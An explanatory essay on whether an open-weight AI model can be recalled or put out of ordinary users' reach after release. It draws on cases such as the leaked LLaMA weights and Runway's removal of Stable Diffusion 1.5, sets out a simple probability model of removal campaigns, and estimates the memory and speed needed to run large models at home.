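# Whether a publicly released AI model can be put out of non-experts' reach after it has spread

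## What would it mean to put a released model out of ordinary people's reach?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published the files that make it work. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama and the models of three Chinese companies, Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts its timeline of key releases with Meta's first LLaMA in February 2023. Since then, the strongest open-weight models have come within months of the strongest private ones, and governments and companies have begun to argue about what anyone could do if an open-weight model proved dangerous after its release. The developer cannot call back the copies, which is why the common answer is "nothing", but most people who use AI never handle a model file. They depend on websites, apps and affordable machines, which a government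 or a company may be able to restrict.

### Weights, tokens and hosts

A language model takes in text and predicts the next piece of text by multiplying and adding with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the predictions are good. They are then stored in files like any other data, and anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model.

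The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A small model may have 8 billion, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, were about 400 times larger than others. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and services often charge by the token.

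Most developers who release a model publish only its weights, and some attach a licence that limits what users may do. People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared, because a fully open source release includes the training data and code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model. Access depends on the weights, which are enough to run the model and change it.

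A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and the user reaches it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude is available only in this way, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. An open-weight model, whose weights the public can download, can also be hosted. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan pointed out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot still sells subscriptions to models whose weights it gives away.

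The difference matters because a host can monitor how people use a model and refuse to serve them. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could detect this and ban the accounts partly because the model runs on a system it oversees. Nobody can monitor use or ban accounts this way when a person runs a model at home.

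### Eradication and ordinary reach

A non-expert here means someone who can install an ordinary app and follow a guide, but cannot program or run a server, and who has a household budget. Technical writers often have someone more skilled in mind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, sets its easiest grade of hacking task at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst.

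"Getting rid of" a released model can mean eradicating it, so that no usable copy remains anywhere. It can also mean putting it out of ordinary people's reach, so that copies remain but finding and running one takes more skill, money or legal risk than most people will bear. One copy on a hard drive in a drawer is enough to prevent eradication, but it doesn't affect ordinary people's access unless the owner shares it.

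Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a published model. But they add that when sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub remove a model, some people struggle to find a copy, and that for many casual malicious users the removal is "a significant barrier". Motivated people can still get the model if someone has saved the files or posted them elsewhere. This is the most direct support in the literature for treating deleting every copy and keeping a model out of ordinary people's reach as separate goals, but it is limited. The report cites only one source for the barrier, which has ties to industry, and gives no count of the people it stopped.

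Tech Policy Press noted in July 2026 that Hugging Face already held two million open models, that many of them run on a laptop, and that most of the laboratories publishing the strongest ones lie outside Washington's reach, so there is "no single kill switch to throw". This objection seems unanswerable if the goal is to eradicate a model. It has less force if the goal is only to put the model out of ordinary people's reach, because several partial measures might achieve that together. Khawam (2026) takes roughly this view of export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the developer loses control at publication but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

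The two million models raise a harder problem, because hiding one achieves little if users can find an equally capable substitute on the same site. Any serious attempt would have to cover a class of models, including the altered copies that users make and share.

The weaker goal of keeping a model out of ordinary people's reach also takes continuing effort, because someone with the skill to run a hidden copy can make it available to everybody again by opening a website or packaging it as an app. Reach is also a matter of degree. A model might be out of reach for nine people in ten this year and for only half of them three years later, even if the law doesn't change.

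### Release and access

The answer depends on the distinction between release and access in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Release determines whether the parts of an AI system are available, while access is whether people can use them in practice. Access has three aspects. Resourcing covers computers and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and skill. Utility is whether the model is useful for what the person wants, in a language the person speaks.

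Their comparison of four leading models from early 2025 shows that publishing a model's weights doesn't always make it more accessible. OpenAI had never published the weights of GPT-4, yet anyone with a browser could use it. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own premises took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips, which made it less accessible by that route than GPT-4.

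Solaiman and her co-authors wrote mainly to inform decisions about release, but their reasoning also applies to losing access after release. If publishing the weights does not by itself give people access, people can lose access while the weights stay published.

### Three ways to reach an open-weight model

The easiest way to use a released model is through a service that hosts it. Because the weights are public, any company with servers can offer one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon and Microsoft alongside specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and notes that competition among them pushes prices toward the cost of computing. In early 2025, a million tokens of output from DeepSeek's V3 cost $1.10, while the chips to run it privately cost about $256,000. The user needs only an account, but the host can keep records, filter requests,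 block the user or stop offering the model.

A second possibility is to rent a machine from a cloud provider, copy the weights onto it and run the model there. The user does not have to buy hardware but still has to set up a server, so this option is mostly theoretical for non-experts unless someone has prepared the setup in advance. The cloud company may know little about what the machine is doing, although it knows who pays for it.

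Last comes local deployment, which means running the model on a machine one owns. There is no account to close and no outsider to see the requests, and once the files are on the disk the model works without an internet connection. (In the vocabulary of Solaiman and colleagues, "self-hosting" covers both the rented machine and the owned one.)

Local deployment has four requirements.

- **A copy of the weights.** People usually get one from the developer's own site or from a library such as Hugging Face. Files can also travel by links on social media or on a USB stick.
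- **A machine that can hold the model.** Small models fit on a personal computer. The largest do not come close: the programming site freeCodeCamp put the memory needed for GLM-5, an open-weight model from early 2026, at roughly 1,490 gigabytes.
- **Software to run it.** Free tools such as Ollama load the weights, and other free projects add a chat window.
- **Enough skill to put these together.** Without a ready-made interface, the user has to prepare the right software environment and configure the model. A good interface removes most of that work.

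Local deployment requires all four conditions at once, so a restriction that removes any one of them for most people stops most people from running a model locally. But the three routes are alternatives, and someone who cannot run a model at home can still use one through a hosting service in a browser. A restriction that does not cover hosting services therefore achieves very little.

Which link matters most depends on the model's size. The largest open-weight models are too expensive for a household to run locally from the day they are released, even without any law restricting them. Ordinary people can use them because hosting services run them. A small model runs on a laptop that millions of people own, so if hosting it were banned, users would just download it. Any restriction would have to target copies of the model or the software that runs it. The line between "large" and "small"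 also shifts as hardware improves and models need less computing power.

### Why anyone would want this, and why others object

The case for restricting access starts with misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can undo that training. Doing so once took time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

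AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) has the most careful measurements of open-weight models' hacking ability. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by then, matched private models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither finding is about lay people. Specialists ran AISI's tests on simulated, undefended networks, and someone attacking a government is unlikely to be deterred by the removal of a download page. Putting a model out of ordinary people's reach matters for hacking to the extent that the model supplies skill they lack.

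The same condition applies in biology, and developers show some sign of taking it seriously. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears a lasting imbalance in which a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

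Abusive imagery is the clearest reason to care about non-experts, because the offender needs no laboratory and no access to anyone's network. According to Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, offenders who make sexual images of children prefer open models, which run offline on the offenders' own devices and leave few opportunities for moderation.

The objections to restriction are substantial, and several come from people who accept the risks. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Microsoft with more than 200 signatories, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that open weights sustain competition, let organisations keep control of their own data, allow outside researchers to look for flaws, and prevent a few providers from becoming single points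 of failure. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. It also lists among their benefits that no provider can change or withdraw the model a user depends on, a benefit that a restriction would remove.

Others put liberty first. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and freedom. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that activists living under authoritarian governments cannot do without these models.

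Amodei, whose company sells only hosted models, also rejects a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The letter's signatories think wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but he thinks the reverse is at least as likely. He would settle the question by requiring tests before release. That may well be the better policy for future models, but it comes too late for one that has already been released.

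Putting such a model out of ordinary users' reach would depend heavily on the companies they use to get and run it, many of which signed the letter. Hugging Face distributes the files, Together AI and Fireworks host the models, Ollama and LM Studio make the software for running them at home, and NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips.

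## Can published copies of a model be recalled?

Hugging Face can delete a model's page immediately, and in the first minutes after release that might remove every public copy. Once other people have downloaded the files, deleting the page doesn't remove their copies. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had saved the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and to GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

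### How one upload becomes many copies

The developer of an open-weight model uploads the weights to its own site or to a library such as Hugging Face. Every download produces a complete copy that works as well as the original. Many people keep a copy without meaning to, because the software that downloads a model often stores it in a cache folder on the user's disk to avoid downloading it again.

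Some users repost the files under their own accounts, creating mirrors, or pages that offer the same model at another address. Others use BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Shutting down one machine doesn't end the sharing, although it stops if everyone who has the complete file goes offline. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way in December 2023. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cited that release in its 2024 report on open weights and described BitTorrent as "designed specifically to evade control by one party".

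Users also change the model. They may quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine) or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). They can also merge it with another model or publish an adapter, a small add-on file that alters its behaviour. They upload the results under new names, and others download and change them again. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that each round makes it harder to tell where a model came from and who is accountable for it.

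Because versions of a model are renamed, a platform cannot find them all by searching for the original title. It can instead compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but this catches only exact copies because even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. Some researchers are trying to embed hidden signals that would still identify a model after someone has altered it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these signals are harder to preserve in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

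Companies also build released models into apps and devices, and their customers may never learn which model they are using. Other copies are on private disks, some of them offline, and nobody keeps a list of these copies.

Download pages partly show how widely a model has spread. The smallest version of Meta's original LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, is available on Hugging Face as huggyllama's *llama-7b*. In February 2025 the site's counter showed 193,615 downloads for the previous month. By then, users had published 590 adapters, 17 fine-tuned versions and three quantised versions of the model. The download figure includes repeated downloads by automated systems, so it doesn't measure how many people have the model. The list of derivatives omits any that their makers didn't link to that page.

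Toh and Jain write that a substantial share of the models in public libraries are altered versions of relatively few base releases, but they do not measure that share. Hugging Face cannot count copies shared by torrent or USB stick, so nobody knows how many copies of any popular model exist.

### Why eradication fails

A removal campaign can be very likely to eliminate any given copy of a model and still be almost certain to miss some. Suppose that N copies exist and that the campaign removes each one independently with probability p. The chance that no copy survives is then p^N. With 1,000 copies and a 99 per cent chance of removing each, the chance of removing them all is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive.

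Suppose a recall campaign has the same, independent chance of removing each copy of a model. For even odds of removing all 1,000 copies, its chance of missing any given copy must be no more than about seven in 10,000. With 100,000 copies, that chance must be no more than about seven in a million. In general, the odds are even when the expected number of surviving copies, N × (1 − p), is about 0.7, where N is the number of copies and p is the chance of removing each one.

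The assumption of independence makes the task look harder than it is in one respect. Many copies are on a few platforms, and a platform can remove hundreds of them with one decision. The number of separate holders therefore matters more than the number of files. If the 1,000 copies were in ten places, and the campaign had a 99 per cent chance of clearing each place completely, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

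Assuming that every copy is equally easy to remove, by contrast, overstates the chance of success. If the authorities have only a 10 per cent chance of finding one particular disk in a drawer, their chance of removing every copy cannot exceed 10 per cent, however well they do elsewhere. The calculation also uses a fixed number of copies, N, although anyone with a surviving copy can make more.

It also leaves out whether an ordinary person could find the copies that survive. Suppose, for illustration, that only one surviving copy in a hundred is somewhere a non-expert would come across it. With 1,000 copies and a 99 per cent removal rate, an average of 0.1 findable copies would survive, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that no findable copy would. The campaign would almost certainly fail to eradicate the model but would probably put it out of ordinary reach, at least until someone reposted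 it.

Similarly, GitHub argued in a comment to NTIA that even content posted publicly on the internet is obscure by default, and that weights become widely available only when people can find them, which depends largely on online platforms. GitHub is one of those platforms and opposed government restrictions on open weights, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much platforms can limit access.

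Official reviews agree that publication is irreversible. NTIA reached that conclusion in 2024 and expected restrictions to work best on models that developers had not yet widely released. But it warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after release.

Bengio and colleagues also list irreversibility among their key findings. Tse and colleagues say that a developer can always release a private model's weights later but cannot take them back after release. Their framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open releases, which makes the admission more persuasive.

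NTIA thought that a model's size and popularity would affect how well takedown requests worked, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

### How Anthropic switched off two hosted models

A developer that keeps its weights private can still suspend access to its models. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department was requiring a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States.

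Officials had not given details in writing, but Anthropic understood that they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It still complied and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

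The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic could do this because its customers didn't have the weights and couldn't run the model without its servers. The developer of an open-weight model, given the same order, could have shut down its own app and deleted its own download page. But every other company hosting the model would have needed a separate order, and people who had already downloaded the files could have kept running the model.

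Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a developer who keeps the weights can also update the safety filters, but cannot do so for a copy that someone else has downloaded. Toh and Jain write that a developer loses its controls over a copy when someone downloads it, but keeps them over the version on its own servers.

Keeping a model's weights private limits access only until someone leaks or steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that stolen weights would carry much the same risks as published ones. Meta had already lost control of a model without any theft from its servers, after it shared the weights with selected outsiders.

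### Meta and the leaked LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a torrent of the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. Users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face. CyberScoop found that LLaMA was easy to download through various torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

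Meta did not deny the leak and started sending takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared one of the requests and warned users not to upload the weights. The project page that the request concerned was already offline.

The most detailed record of the campaign is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak. It made a copyright claim against a repository called llama-dl for allegedly hosting the model or helping people download it. The notice also alleged that all or most of the repository's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied it to the entire network of 403 repositories.

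So a single complaint could remove hundreds of pages from GitHub, but it did not affect the torrents, which did not depend on it, or keep the model off Hugging Face permanently. The page with 193,615 monthly downloads offered the original weights almost two years later. Its uploader asked visitors to use the files only if Meta had granted them access, so compliance depends largely on their honesty.

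It is hard to say whether ordinary people lost access to the first Llama model, because Meta had approved applicants case by case and the public could get it only through the leak. In the first weeks, people still had to know how to use a torrent and set up the model. The takedowns probably made it harder to find for a while, but nobody seems to have measured how many people gave up looking. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models itself, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first. The episode shows that a limited copyright campaign failed, but it is weaker evidence of what a longer campaign with government support might have achieved.

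### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, generates images from written descriptions. Its developers trained it using a large public index of online images, which Stanford researchers later found contained links to sexually explicit images of children. The researchers also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit imagery. Stanford researcher David Thiel called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce images of child abuse.

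Runway, a New York company, removed its page for the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the removal came days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still publicly accessible. Runway said it removed the page because it had planned to retire research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

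Comfy Org, the group behind the image-making program ComfyUI, uploaded a replacement to the same platform, Hugging Face, at around the same time. The file list of its *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, as of 26 December 2024, dates the upload to four months earlier. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, Comfy Org describes one of the archive's two model files as "hash-identical" to Runway's original. The other stores the same model's weights in fewer bits, which reduces the file from 4.27 to 2.13 gigabytes. If Hugging Face had searched for the hash of Runway's file, it would have found the larger copy and missed the smaller one. It doesn't seem to have been trying to remove either, since a member of its staff edited the archive's description that autumn.

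The removal did cause some trouble. On 30 August a developer posting as dn6 warned users of Diffusers, a popular code library for running image models, that one way of loading models had stopped working for some people. The software looked up its settings on Runway's page, which no longer existed. People who had Runway's files in their cache were unaffected. Everyone else had to change a line of code to point to another model's page while the developers worked on a permanent fix.

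A user called aki0327 found the page missing while trying to download the model for further training. The user assumed the problem was an unaccepted licence and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Someone replied that Runway had deleted the page and gave the address of another with the same content, so the user could still get the model.

These posts are weak evidence about the general public. Both concern people already comfortable with technical software, and anyone who saw an error message and gave up probably wouldn't have posted about it. A complete beginner might well have lost access for a time. But the obstacle was small, because the replacement was on the same well-known site and others were willing to point to it. Runway also removed only its own page and made no public attempt to suppress the copies, so the case doesn't show whether a coordinated withdrawal would work.

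Advance warning makes copying easier still. Users of Civitai, a site where people share image models, began to organise an archive on the chat service Discord because the site had said that payment companies were pressing it to change its rules. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that Civitai users had downloaded the models and reposted them on Hugging Face. Hundreds of people were in the Discord channel, where members were still finding and sharing removed models. These models were derivatives, so their survival did not depend on the original developers' download pages.

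### Why a developer cannot force an update

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a published model may prefer to repair the model rather than withdraw it. It can publish corrected weights but cannot install them on other people's machines. A phone app can update itself because its maker built in a connection for that purpose, but a weights file is only a set of numbers that a separate program reads. Existing copies keep working the same way after the developer releases a newer version.

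To receive a correction to a published model, users have to hear about it, download the new files, which can be hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and replace the old ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a hosted model can give every user a fix at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

Correcting a model's original weights does not change the derivatives that others have already fine-tuned from them. The maker of each derivative would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, then persuade users to switch. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, an unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

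Some users will also deliberately keep the old version if the update makes the model reject requests they want answered. They don't need much skill to do so. As Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

An update can still reach a large part of the public if other companies cooperate. A hosting service can replace the weights on its servers overnight, and an app maker can include the corrected model in its next release. Most of their users would get the new version without doing anything. Tse and colleagues accept that if developers conclude only after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from this wider group of companies and platforms. These updates would not change the copies people already run on their own computers.

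## What does a computer need in order to run a large model?

The number of people who could keep using a withdrawn model at home depends on their computers. A computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, and it must read them fast enough to answer in a reasonable time. Two short formulas estimate these limits fairly well and show why a gaming PC can run a good model with 27 billion parameters, but almost no household can run Kimi K3, which is about a hundred times larger.

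### How much memory a model takes

Memory here means the fast memory a processor works from, not the disk where files sit when the computer is off. In most desktop PCs the graphics card has its own memory, separate from the rest of the machine's. Apple's computers and a few others have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. In either case, the amount a model needs is roughly:

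**bytes of memory ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory**

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. BLOOM, which the BigScience research project published in 2022, has 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for published weights, they take up 352 GB. At 4 bits they take up 88 GB. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, takes up 54 GB at 16 bits and about 14 GB at 4. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1.4 TB (1,400 GB) even at 4 bits.

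Real files are somewhat larger than this. The 4-bit version of the Qwen model that bartowski recommends to most users in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* is 17.8 GB, or a little over 5 bits per weight, because the compression software stores extra numbers for scaling groups of weights and keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Kimi K3 has a similar overhead. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, but only most of the model is in that format. The rest is at 16 bits, so the download is 1.56 TB.

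The second term in the formula, working memory, grows with the length of the text. For each token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. The model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B* gives enough detail to work out the amount. The model has 64 layers, of which 16 keep a full record of the text. Each of those stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers per token, and each number normally takes two bytes:

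16 layers × 2 sets × 4 × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

A conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 0.7 GB of working memory. At the model's standard maximum of 262,144 tokens, this reaches 17 GB, about as much as the 4-bit weights. Sixteen of the model's layers keep a record that grows with the text, while the other 48 keep one of fixed size. If all 64 kept a growing record, text of the maximum length would need nearly 70 GB, so a model's design can matter as much as its parameter count when the text is long.

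### What quantisation costs in quality

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, does more than any other technique to let small machines run large models. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number only 16, and a 2-bit number only four. The software divides the weights into small blocks, rounds each weight to one of the permitted values, and stores a scale for each block so that the program can recover approximate weights.

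One way to measure the damage from compression is to give the original and compressed models the same text and count how often both rank the same token as the most likely to come next. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models and software to run them, reports this measure for Qwen 3.8 27B in its guide *Qwen3.8*. A 4-bit version matched the original on 92 per cent of tokens in chat and 97 per cent in computer code. A 2-bit version, which at 9 GB is a sixth of the original size, matched it on 82.5 per cent.

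Unsloth calls this figure "accuracy", which is misleading because some differences between models matter much more than others. Choosing "large" instead of "big" is harmless, but a different token in a calculation or a line of code can spoil everything after it, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens. Test scores are a better guide to what the user loses. Unsloth also tested the previous model, Qwen 3.6, on three standard exams in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and found that the 8-bit and 4-bit versions scored about the same as the original.

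Compressing a model to 8 bits loses almost no quality, and bartowski describes the 8-bit Qwen file as "generally unneeded" because smaller ones are nearly as good. Four bits is the usual compromise. NVIDIA's *Develop Local AI Apps* recommends 4-bit versions to developers because they are faster and lose little quality. Below 4 bits, the loss grows quickly and depends heavily on who did the compressing. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* compares two 2-bit versions of that model using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a test text, with 1 being perfect. Unsloth's own 711 GB file scored 2.1, while another group's 725 GB file scored 96, which makes it useless. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

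### Why memory speed limits writing speed

A model handles a request in two stages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the first as limited by computing power: the machine processes all the tokens of the user's text and builds up the working memory. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. To produce each token, the processor has to read every weight the model uses, do a fairly small amount of arithmetic with it, and start again for the next token. The processor usually spends most of this time waiting for data. The upper limit on writing speed is therefore:

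**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second. A computer with 273 GB/s can read the 17.8 GB of Qwen 3.8 27B about 15 times a second, so it can write at most about 15 tokens a second by this method. Quantisation helps too, because a file half the size takes half the time to read.

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so even 15 tokens a second can mean a long wait, although a person reads at only perhaps five or six. At 10 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take five minutes.

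In the comparisons below, a usable speed means at least 10 tokens a second, which is tolerable for conversation and slow for anything longer.

A model writes more slowly in long conversations because the computer also has to read the working memory for every new token. With the Qwen model at its maximum conversation length, this doubles the data read per token and halves the maximum speed. In Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026), a laptop running gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 88 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of text in memory and 65 with 32,000.

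### How mixture-of-experts models changed the calculation

In a dense model such as BLOOM or Qwen 3.8 27B, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time.

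If every parameter is stored at 4 bits, the 104 billion parameters that Kimi K3 uses for each token take up 52 GB. BLOOM would need 88 GB per token, so a computer would read less data per token for Kimi K3, even though it is 16 times the size of BLOOM. The computer still has to store all 1.4 TB of Kimi K3, because the next token may need different experts.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, dense models of about 70 billion parameters were the practical limit on a high-end MacBook for more than a year. Running one at 4 bits meant reading about 40 GB for each token, which limited its speed to between 8 and 12 tokens a second. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. Vijey's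 *NVIDIA vs. AMD vs. Apple* (2026) reports that it takes up about 61 GB and runs at up to 30 tokens a second on a small AMD computer with 128 GB of memory. A dense model of 61 GB could not reach 5 tokens a second on that machine.

### What current machines can hold and run

The table applies both formulas to six kinds of machine. The phone and laptop rows use round figures for common current models, and the other rows use the manufacturers' specifications. The two ceilings are calculated limits, in tokens per second, for models with 4-bit weights. They are based on the actual file size for Qwen (17.8 GB) and the theoretical size for BLOOM (88 GB), and they do not account for working memory or methods that produce several tokens at once.

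| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for Qwen 3.8 27B | Ceiling for BLOOM | Largest models at a usable speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8–12 GB | 60–80 GB/s | does not fit | does not fit | about 4 billion parameters |
| Typical laptop | 16 GB | 90–150 GB/s | does not fit | does not fit | about 8 billion |
| PC with an RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB on the card | 1,800 GB/s | 101 | does not fit | about 30 billion |
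| Apple M5 Max, laptop or desktop | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | 34 | 7 | dense, 70 billion; mixture-of-experts, 120–170 billion |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 15 | 3 | dense, about 30 billion; mixture-of-experts, 120 billion or more |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 67 | 14 | mixture-of-experts, about 1 trillion at 2 bits |

Kimi K3 has no column because none of these machines can hold it at 4 bits.

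A typical laptop has 16 GB of memory, slightly too little for the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Unsloth puts the total memory needed at 17 to 19 GB for a 4-bit version and 11 to 13 GB for a 2-bit one, so the 2-bit version might just fit if the owner closed nearly everything else. An 8-billion-parameter model is a more realistic choice. At 4 bits it takes between 4 and 5 GB, and a laptop with 120 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate up to about 27 tokens a second with it.

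The RTX 5090 has the fastest memory in the table but not much of it. If a model is too big for the card, the software can leave part of it in the PC's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. Suppose a 40 GB dense model has 30 GB on the card and 10 GB in ordinary memory that supplies 90 GB/s. Reading the part on the card takes 17 milliseconds, while reading the quarter in ordinary memory takes 111, almost nine-tenths of the total. The machine can therefore write no more than about 8 tokens a second. This is why bartowski advises people who want speed to choose a file one or two gigabytes smaller than the card's memory.

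NVIDIA's DGX Spark makes the opposite compromise, with room for large models but less speed. The Decoder's *Early reviews suggest Nvidia may have found another way* reports NVIDIA's claim that the Spark can run models of up to 200 billion parameters at 4 bits. A model that size would take up 100 GB, which fits in the Spark's memory. But a dense one could not exceed 3 tokens a second, so the claim is useful mainly for mixture-of-experts models. In the early tests that The Decoder summarised, the Spark generated between 14 and 49 tokens a second, depending on the model and how many requests it handled at once.

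The M5 Ultra combines a large memory with high bandwidth. Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications list 96 GB of memory as standard, with 256 and 512 GB as options. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* gives the size of that earlier Moonshot model, which has a trillion parameters, as 610 GB in full and 350 GB at 2 bits, so the 2-bit version fits in the 512 GB Mac Studio. K2.6's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, used 32 billion parameters per token. If K2.6 does the same, its calculated maximum speed on this machine is around 100 tokens a second, and even a quarter of that would be comfortable to use.

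### How calculated speeds compare with tested ones

For dense models on Apple's machines, measured speeds come close to the formula's ceiling. Hardware Corner tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 6 bits, a file of about 23.5 GB. The M5 Max laptop generated 24 tokens a second against a ceiling of 26. The RTX 5090 has three times the laptop's bandwidth but was only twice as fast, generating 49 tokens a second against a ceiling of 77. The anonymous *Apple M5 Max AI Model Benchmarks 2026* reports 13.4 tokens a second for a dense 70-billion-parameter model on the M5 Max, where the ceiling for a 40 GB file would be about 15.

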